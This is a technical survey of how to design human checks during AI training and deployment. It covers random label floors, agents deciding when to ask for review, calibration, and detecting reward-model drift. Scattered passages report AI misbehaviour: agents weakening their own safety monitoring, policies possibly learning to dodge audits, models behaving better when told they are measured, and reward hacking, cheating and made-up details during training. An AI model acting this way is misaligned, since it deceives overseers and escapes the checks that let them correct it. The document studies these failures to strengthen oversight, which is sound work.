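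Choosing cases can also amplify the effect of an automatic judge's biases. Suppose a judge overrates the longer answer on half of the questions and underrates it by the same amount on the other half. With random questions, the two errors cancel out. If the selection rule picks mostly questions from the first half, the reward model learns to favour length. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that accounts for this by estimating how the judge's preferences differ from people's and by not relying on pairs where it cannot distinguish the two.

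The experiment used 17 judges and recorded conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The rule picked 256 to 1,024 comparisons for a judge to label, and a separate sample supplied 32 to 512 human labels. Regret here is how far the resulting policy is from one based on human preferences.

| Comparisons the judge labels | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
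|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most uncertain | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Standard optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Their rule | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Collecting no new labels gave a regret of 8.86, and picking the most uncertain comparisons did worse. The better rules at least halved regret compared with random selection but hardly changed accuracy. The paper's rule also depends on earlier data about the judge's errors. In a simulation with little such data, a simpler rule that ignored the judge's bias had lower regret.

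Other methods choose the overall mix of labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a 2025 method that predicts how well a reward model would do with different mixtures of human and automatic labels, and picks the best mixture. The HyPER experiments tested reward models and best-of-n selection, but not whether the gains carry over to training a policy. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides one budget between correct labels and human judgements of AI outputs, using a small labelled dataset to decide which cases get which.

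### What a random floor would give up

To judge how useful a floor is, an overseer needs to know whether a study collected any random labels alongside the chosen ones, whether it tested the result on different kinds of cases, and whether it drew its evaluation cases independently of the rule for choosing labels.

| Study | Random labels alongside chosen ones | Test on different kinds of cases | Independent evaluation cases |
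|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | No | Yes, public benchmarks | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Random questions, chosen answers | No | Yes, but with the same simulated labeller |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Every question, chosen answers | Yes, public benchmarks | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | No | Yes, general benchmarks | Yes, but often with the same judge |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, other mathematics tests | Yes |
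| Du and colleagues | A separate human sample | No | Yes |

Using the same judge for training and evaluation can be misleading even if the cases are new. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty answers to all 16 sampled questions while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%.

None of the six studies changed the labellers' preferences partway through training, as new drug guidance would. Their results therefore measure how quickly a rule learns fixed preferences, and provide little evidence about the changes a floor is meant to detect. They can still help to estimate how much a floor would slow learning.

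Suppose a chosen label teaches as much as k random ones, and the overseer draws a share f of the labels at random. Compared with random labels alone, the saving is

1 − 1/((1 − f)k + f)

The table applies this to the two savings Melo and colleagues found and to a hypothetical saving of 90%.

| Saving with no random labels | 10% random | 20% random | 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
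| 33% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| 68% | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% | 88% | 84% |

These are shares of the labels, not of the answers. If the pharmacist grades 20 random answers and 30 chosen ones out of every 1,000, the floor is 2% of answers but 40% of labels. The formula assumes the benefits of labels simply add up. If the most informative cases run out, replacing the last few chosen labels with random ones loses even less benefit than the formula predicts. Even if the model learned nothing from random labels, drawing 20% of labels at random would raise the total needed by only a quarter.

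Making 10% to 20% of the labels random would therefore reduce the saving by about one to five percentage points in these examples. The overseer can also build the floor into the rule by setting a minimum selection probability, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does for human comparisons of language models. The floor improves the result when a rule is worse than chance. For example, if the model learns half as much from each chosen label as from a random one, making 20% of the labels random raises the total learned by 20%.

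## Language-model agents that decide for themselves when to ask

An acquisition rule is separate from the model and picks the cases to ask about. A model that works as an agent, for example by writing software over many steps, can also decide to stop and ask a person. Suppose the hospital's model is drafting a prescription for a child, and the notes don't give the child's weight. It can ask the pharmacist for the weight, or write the prescription and ask her to check it. Only the second request is a reward query, because knowing the weight helps the model write the prescription but doesn't show whether the prescription is right.

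Training also affects requests for missing information and requests for a check differently. Without the weight, the model will probably get the dose wrong, so a reward for correct work already encourages it to ask. A check may expose a mistake, which can give the model a reason not to ask for one. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns requests for missing information.

### When asking is worthwhile

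Suppose an error that nobody reviews costs 10, and a review costs 1 and always catches the error. If the chance of an error is p, not asking costs 10p on average and asking costs 1, so the model should ask when p is above 10%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the general rule. The model should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

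which is 90% here. They prove that no other threshold has an expected cost as low, provided the model's estimates are accurate.

The rule counts only the current task. If the review also teaches the model something worth 0.5 on later tasks, the threshold falls to a 5% chance of error. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 20%. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can drop when requests become very frequent or rushed, which would also raise the threshold.

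An overconfident model applies the rule with too low an estimate of its chance of error. If it estimates 5% on every task, its estimated loss from not asking is 0.5 per task, less than the loss of 1 from a review, so it never asks. If the true chance is 20%, it loses 2 per task on average instead of 1. A model that estimates 20% when the true chance is 5% always asks, and loses 1 per task instead of an average of 0.5. Needless reviews waste at most 1 per task, but an overconfident model that is always wrong loses 9 more per task than it would by asking.

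Estimates that are too low can still be useful if they rank the tasks correctly. Suppose half the tasks have a 2% chance of error and half have a 38% chance, but the model estimates 1% and 9%. It never asks, and its average loss is 2 per task. If the overseer sends every task with an estimated risk above 5% to the pharmacist, the average loss falls to 0.6. But to find that cut-off, the overseer needs grades for both groups, including tasks on which the model would not have asked.

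On a long task, the agent can also wait for more evidence before asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a model update its estimated chance of success as it works and pass the task to a stronger model when that looks worthwhile. In simulations, the best threshold for asking differed from one that ignores the option of asking later. The method's guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are, and it failed in simulations where they were poor. An agent might find the answer without help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares policies that search first with policies that ask at once, and scores each decision by how much it raises the expected cost above that of the best available choice.

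### How training shapes the requests

To train a model to ask, designers add a request to its possible actions and reward the results. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, uses these rewards for a language model that decides whether to ask, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Model does not ask | −1 | 1 |

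If q is the chance that the question is needed, asking earns q − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2q. The model should therefore ask when

q > (1 + c)/3

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 37%. With c = 0 it would still be 33%, because a needless question also forfeits the reward of 1 for correctly going ahead. A hospital where an error costs ten times as much as a review needs a threshold of 10%, so the designer would have to change the table's penalty for a missed question from −1 to −9. A designer who sets these rewards by feel is therefore also setting a threshold, perhaps without noticing.

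*StateAlign* (2026) builds the penalty into the task. If the agent acts before it has the information it needs, the episode ends with no reward. Otherwise, each step before the agent acts multiplies the reward by 0.8. A question that takes one step reduces a reward of 1 to 0.8, so the agent should ask when there is more than a 20% chance that it needs the information. A separate penalty for extra calls can raise this threshold.

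A penalty on questions can also suppress useful ones. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) gives a small bonus for good interactions and subtracts 0.1 for questions that take the user moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for those that take a lot.

| Training reward | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
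| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

With the penalty alone, the share of good questions rose from 51% to 90%, but their number fell by 70%. Adding the bonus restored only a small part of the loss. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the missing questions would have prevented, which the share of good questions does not measure.

Other designs tie the reward for asking to the final result. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), helpful questions earn credit only if the final answer is correct. This stops the model from collecting rewards for questions alone, but a sensible question followed by a wrong answer earns no credit. Rewarding results can also reinforce lucky guesses. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) therefore looks for the sequence of actions with the best average reward over many attempts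 and possible meanings of the request, and trains on examples of that sequence. It also includes the penalties in the model's input, so an overseer could change the penalty for asking without retraining the model.

### Whether agents ask for what they are missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or obscured, such as what length of pit stop counts as "quick" in a question about motor racing. An agent can't guess these details, so it has to ask for them. Another language model stands in for the person being asked and supplies a detail only if the question targets it specifically.

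When given all the information, four leading models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they completed 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. The table combines the results for both kinds of task and includes two later models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Gaps the model asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
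|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 18% | 56% |

Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, their harmonic mean, so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%.

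The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but did not always act on it. It pursued the wrong goal or made something up in 20 failures on database tasks, and in eight of these it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model separately on 120 tasks of each kind, adding 0.3 for a relevant question and subtracting 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. With these rewards alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A further reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold to about 15% in a task with four gaps. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. Training only on database tasks also improved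 the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The designers could reward each question correctly because they knew every gap in advance, but a hospital would not have a list of the gaps.

Newer models do better when their instructions tell them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from software jobs worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance website Upwork. The agent can ask a simulated client as many questions as it chooses, then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%.

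Li, Wang and colleagues also measured the value of asking for two weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between having no contact and having the full requirements for Luna, and about half for Flash. But the agents knew they had to ask, so the test measures how well they question a client, not whether they recognise when to do so.

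Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work, while clarifying an input stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, any clarification made the result worse than never asking. These results fit the argument for early queries, since information can improve only the work still to come. Yet an agent may have to start work before it knows what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access.

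### Whether agents know when they need a check

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran the experiment that comes closest to having a model ask for a check. Eight language models predicted human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or leave the decision to a person. To separate this choice from the model's confidence, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule had been in similar cases.

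The estimated accuracy at which a model would hand over half its decisions was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, while two other models usually handed over decisions even at the highest accuracies. A threshold of 53% is appropriate when an error is about twice as bad as having to do a review, and 91% when it is 11 times as bad. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so an overseer who switches to a larger model from the same family may get quite a different number of requests.

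The researchers then set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for handing over, which makes 75% the correct threshold. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time by default, 64% when told the penalties, and 79% when told the penalties and allowed to reason first. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, it was right in every case but one, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. It had learned to apply the threshold, but it still relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt for how likely it was to be wrong. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

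Coding agents are poor at estimating how likely their solutions are to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of each model review the model's solutions to 100 software tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
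| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If the penalty is 3 for an error and 1 for a review, the model should request a review when the chance of error is above 33%. A model that estimates a 27% chance of error on every task never requests one. If its true failure rate is 65%, its average penalty is 1.95 per task, compared with 1 if it requested a review every time. When the reviewing copy of the model was told to look for bugs, it rated 45% of failed solutions at least 70% likely to succeed, down from 72%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, and rescaling the original estimates would have worked better.

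An agent may judge its own work more accurately after finishing it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how often a successful attempt had a higher stated confidence than a failed one, where 50% is chance. The average was 85% at the end but at most 60% halfway through. The agents often dropped one line of search and started another, so their confidence in the abandoned search was a poor guide to whether the final answer would be correct. On coding tasks, where early actions are harder to undo, the halfway figure was between 66% and 78% for three of the models.

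For research tasks, this is a reason to wait until the work is finished before deciding whether to check it. But relying on final confidence may still leave too many errors. Taking their averages together, about 62 of every 100 attempts failed. A rule that sends every answer with a confidence below 90% to a reviewer would select about 54 of the 100, including 47 of the failures. The 46 unreviewed answers would still contain 15 failures, or about a third. If a missed error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the rule costs about 204 per 100 tasks, compared with 100 for reviewing everything.

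Training can make stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewards a model at each step with

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is here its stated chance of success, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the true chance is 80%. An agent that states 80% earns 0.84 on average, and one that states 95% earns 0.8175, so the accurate number earns more. After training in simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12, and the agent completed no fewer tasks than before. The improvement came mostly from recognising hard tasks at the start. The agent was still much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

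The simulator supplied Y automatically, but at the hospital the pharmacist would have to grade the work to provide it. If she graded only the cases the model chose, nothing would correct its confidence on the others.

### Stops by the model and interruptions by people

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The table gives the most common reasons.

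| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it lacked | 32% |
| To ask for test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
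| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Requests for approval come closest to asking for a check, but they concern a planned action rather than finished work. The largest group of interruptions includes corrections, so people caught some problems that Claude had not raised.

The comparison cannot show whether the model or the user is better at finding errors. If Claude has already asked about a problem, the user has no reason to interrupt, and neither count includes mistakes that both missed. Claude also classified the reasons itself. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

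Experienced users let Claude run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for problems, which works only if they can recognise them.

### What the agent knows and what it misses

The best argument for letting the agent decide when to ask is that it has information the overseer lacks. It has read the files, run the tests and chosen between interpretations that a reviewer may never hear about. Claude Opus 4.6 found most of the gaps in the database tasks only by exploring the database, so an overseer who read only the task descriptions would probably have missed them. The agent can also raise a problem before it builds further work on a wrong assumption.

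The argument against letting the agent decide when to ask is that it uses the same beliefs to do the work and to judge whether the work needs checking. On database tasks where the GPT models could ask for help, wrong beliefs caused 79% to 84% of their reasoning failures. An agent that thinks it has permission won't ask for it, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

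Some designs therefore add reviews that do not depend on the agent's doubts. In *Agent-Native Applications*, the agent can request human input, but the designer can also require a review before certain actions, and a coordinating program can start one if costs mount or behaviour looks unusual. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent raises important ambiguities before carrying out a plan and reviews its results before reporting them. By default, the review of results starts after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, however confident the agent is. The agent still does this review itself, so it may miss its own errors.

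## Putting a query rule together and checking that it works

Suppose the hospital trains its model for a million episodes and can pay for 10,000 gradings, or about 2,500 hours of pharmacists' time. It could divide the gradings as follows.

| Part of the rule | Labels | Answers the pharmacists grade |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phase | 3,000 | Varied answers, before reinforcement learning starts |
| Random floor | 3,000 | One answer drawn at random from every 333 finished episodes |
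| Chosen queries | 4,000 | 300 in each tenth of the run, with 1,000 in reserve |

The split is illustrative, and another task could justify quite different shares.

The opening phase has to produce a usable reward model, which took more than about 2,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Its 3,000 labels leave some margin, although they are grades, which are not equivalent to comparisons. A much larger opening phase would add little, since doubling it to 6,000 labels raises the achievable gain by only about 4% under Aouad and colleagues' √log M rule. Some of the answers graded in this phase should come from pharmacists or other models, because the untrained model's own answers may be too similar.

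The floor checks 0.3% of episodes, which gives the hospital 300 random labels in each tenth of the run. This is slightly below the 0.39% that the floor formula gives at c = 1 for a single change in a million rounds, if the change lowers reward by 0.3 and takes 50 grades to notice. If about 70% of answers are right, 300 labels estimate that share with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and 150 labels would give 3.7 points. The floor takes 43% of the labels after the opening phase, which is a large share. If chosen labels alone would save 33% compared with random ones, this floor reduces the saving to 22%.

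The chosen queries get the largest share because they should find the most mistakes to correct. The model marks answers for checking, and in each tenth a program randomly picks 100 of them to send to the pharmacists. An acquisition rule picks another 200 answers. The reserve is used for extra labels when one of the checks below fails.

### Fixing the number of chosen queries

The acquisition rule should pick a set number of answers, not every answer above a threshold. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against a reward model and audited some of the answers. An audit replaced the reward model's score with that of two stronger reward models, and subtracted a penalty if the original score was much too high. Their targeted rule audited answers that the main reward model scored well above the score from a second reward model. They set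 the threshold to audit 5% of answers, but the rate rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. The same drift would turn a planned 4,000 queries into about 6,600.

Random audits worked about as well as targeted ones, with both raising the trained model's win rate by a little under 0.3 percentage points per thousand audits. Under the targeted rule, about 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The policy may have been learning to avoid audits, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

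The experiment also gives a reason not to attach large fines to rare checks. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 gave a win rate of 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. Auditing 20% with a fine of 5, which has the same expected fine, gave 71.4%. Matching that expected fine at the hospital's 0.3% checking rate would require a fine of about 333, so a few fined answers would dominate training. The hospital should use the random labels to correct the reward model instead.

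### Keeping labels and training in step

The nearest published match to this design is a 2019 experiment at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models for 2 million episodes and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. The required number of labels before episode n was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/E)²)

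where N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N the total number and E the number of episodes. With the hospital's figures, this schedule would require 8,250 labels by the halfway point and only 70 in the last tenth. The hospital's even schedule keeps more labels for the end, when the model's answers differ most from those in the opening phase.

Ziegler and colleagues also collected validation samples at a constant rate. People chose the best of four answers, two from the original model and two from the current one. The team used the samples first to measure progress and then to train the reward model. The hospital can use its random labels twice in the same way, as long as it records the reward model's prediction before training on the grade.

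For summaries of online posts, people preferred the policy trained with labels collected throughout the run over one trained only with labels on the original model's answers 71% of the time. The two policies did equally well at continuing a text in a given style. Collecting labels during training therefore seems most useful when the task is hard enough for the policy to move well away from its starting point.

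### Comparing predictions with grades

After each tenth of the run, the hospital should compare the reward model's average prediction with the pharmacists' average grade on the 300 random answers. Suppose the prediction is 0.80 and the grade is 0.70. If the pharmacists mark answers only right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/300), or about 0.026, so the gap of 0.10 is nearly four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

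With ten such comparisons, a threshold of two standard errors would give a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of three standard errors, or a gap of about 0.08, reduces that chance to under 3%. This higher threshold would usually miss a gap of 0.05 in a single tenth, but the same gap over four tenths is again nearly four standard errors.

The hospital should also calculate how much of the predicted improvement is real. Wang and colleagues use the measure

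capture index = 1 − (true gain)/(predicted gain)

If the prediction and the grade both started at 0.60, the predicted gain is 0.20, the true gain is 0.10 and the index is 0.5. Their main reinforcement learning runs ended with an index between 0.41 and 0.66. In one run, the true reward stopped rising at step 370 of 600 while the predicted reward kept rising. True reward hardly fell in any of the runs, so an overseer who waits for grades to fall may wait until the end of the run.

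Someone should read the graded answers as well as average the grades. Two of the reward models in that study were equally accurate on test data but encouraged opposite faults. Policies trained against the first model made up details in at least 97% of questions about things that do not exist. Policies trained against the second left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the language model. At the hospital, a gap of 0.10 could come from invented trial results or from telling every ward to phone the pharmacist.

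Ordinary questions may not expose the first fault, so Wang and colleagues wrote roughly 300 questions about invented things such as studies, laws and companies. The hospital could write similar questions about invented drugs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests alongside human judgements of cases kept out of training.

These comparisons are reliable only if the grades are accurate. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and people rated the results highly, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If pharmacists favour answers with a neat dosing table, the predictions and the grades can agree while both are too high. A slower second reading of one random check in 20, or 150 over the run, would give some protection. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers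 each to measure agreement.

The comparison also fails if the model can tell which answers the pharmacists will grade. In a test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from one environment, but the hospital can run a similar test outside training. If pharmacists grade 300 answers with such a line and 300 without it, they can detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%.

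### Tracking what the model and the rule ask about

The program can count the model's marks on all 100,000 answers in each tenth without labels. Suppose the model marks 8% of answers in the first tenth and 3% in the sixth. The random checks help to explain the fall. The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both tenths, with 30 of the 300 randomly checked answers wrong, but it marked 18 of the 30 wrong answers in the first tenth and only six in the sixth. The failure rate among unmarked answers has therefore risen from 4% to 8%.

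The subject of the marked answers matters too. If one question in ten concerns a child, and these questions' share of all marks falls from 10% to 2% while their answers fail as often as before, the model has largely stopped marking problems in that area. Each tenth has only about 30 random checks on children's questions, so the hospital may need to combine several tenths or sample these questions at a higher rate.

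To check the acquisition rule, the hospital should compare the reward model's errors on the answers the rule picked with its errors on random ones. If the errors are about the same size, the rule is not finding the reward model's weak points, and the hospital could reassign some of the rule's 200 picks to the floor. If nearly all the picks concern one drug, a limit per drug would help.

### Telling the causes apart

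A gap between predictions and grades can mean that the reward has changed or that the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. To tell which, pharmacists can regrade 100 answers from the opening phase, mixed with new ones so they don't know which are old. If ten verdicts normally change by chance, in either direction, the net change has a standard deviation of about three answers. A net drop of 12 in the number of answers graded correct would therefore be strong evidence that the guidance or the pharmacists' standards have changed.

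| What the checks find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers get lower grades than before | Drift in the reward | Drop outdated labels, use the reserve on affected questions and refit the reward model |
| Predictions rise, grades level off and old answers keep their grades | Over-optimisation | Stop, label current answers, refit the reward model and restart the policy |
| The gap appears only on a new kind of question | Distribution shift | Use the reserve on that kind of question |
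| The model marks fewer answers and more unmarked ones fail | Skipped queries | Remove any penalty for marking and raise the floor where marks have fallen |
| The model marks fewer answers and fewer unmarked ones fail | The model has learned the task | Leave the rule as it is |

More than one cause can be present. The hospital should deal with drift first, since a reward model fitted to outdated grades will disagree with the pharmacists even if the policy has not exploited it. To address over-optimisation, the hospital should label current answers before trying the restart that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, because restarting against the same reward model would probably lead to the same errors.

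A missing mark may also mean that the model did not notice its mistake. The hospital can check this with a separate honesty report like OpenAI's confessions. If the model admits in the report to mistakes it left unmarked, the incentives for marking need to change. If it leaves them out of the report too, it needs more graded examples of those mistakes.

Stopping a large run is practical. A trade-press article, Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, quotes OpenAI as saying it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it tested its training environments and extended its monitoring.

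### What laboratories have published

Laboratories have published a lot about labels for training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. Later batches were generally larger, the opposite of a declining schedule. As the models improved, annotators more often found the two answers nearly equal, so later comparisons were probably harder to make.

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new labels in every round and made the prompts harder where the model lagged. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic also collected labels on updated models. It expected these models' answers to improve the reward model at high scores, where there were few earlier examples. Anthropic typically repeated the process weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from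 Human Feedback* (2023).

Recently described reviews of training rely mostly on automatic graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes sampling episodes at every training step. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the model being trained had cheated by getting answers from outside the task and whether training had rewarded the cheating. In a large group of coding environments, the rate of rewarded cheating was about 0.06%. At that rate, the hospital's 3,000 random checks would find about two cases.

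Human reviewers found that some computer-use tasks showed a login screen without providing a password, and that training rewarded the model for guessing one. Such behavior can be hard for automatic graders to classify. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment, found that about half encouraged or allowed cheating, and removed those from future runs. Its earlier tests had missed the problem partly because they used less capable models.

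Experts also read hundreds of transcripts, sampled "by a variety of means", so it is unclear how many were chosen at random. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic sampled several tens of thousands of transcripts from across much of training and had other Claude models summarise them. The review found that the model increasingly made up missing information, such as a price of $8,400 for three water heaters that it could not look up. Neither review describes a fixed rate of random expert grading that the hospital could copy.

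### Adapting the rule to other runs

In a short run with stable rewards, the overseer can sensibly stop querying early. Suppose a program chooses among a few fixed replies for 2,000 rounds, and nobody expects the guidance to change. With K = 1 and c = 1, Fixed-N queries the first 100 rounds and then stops. A 0.3% floor would add about six gradings, too few to detect anything useful. This does not apply if training keeps changing the replies.

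In a long deployment, the hospital should set the floor according to how long it can tolerate an undetected change. If the model answers 500 questions a day, a 0.3% floor takes 200 days to collect 300 labels. A 2% floor takes 30 days and requires about two and a half hours of a pharmacist's time per day. The hospital should also give recent labels more weight. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano similarly imagines a learner that keeps track of when its data arrived so that it can follow trends.

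Checking an action afterwards can't undo irreversible harm. With a 0.3% floor, an average of about 332 harmful actions would go unchecked before a pharmacist saw one. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the open internet. A later scan, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found the same four incidents, but a scan of finished episodes could not have prevented them.

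The hospital should instead require approval before the model can send a prescription or delete a record. A program should recognise these actions from the command the model issues, so that the model does not decide which ones need approval. If one episode in 1,000 includes such an action, the approvals use about 1,000 of the 10,000 gradings. The hospital should also keep the random floor, because the approvals cover only the listed actions. If no pharmacist is available, the program should hold the prescription until one is.
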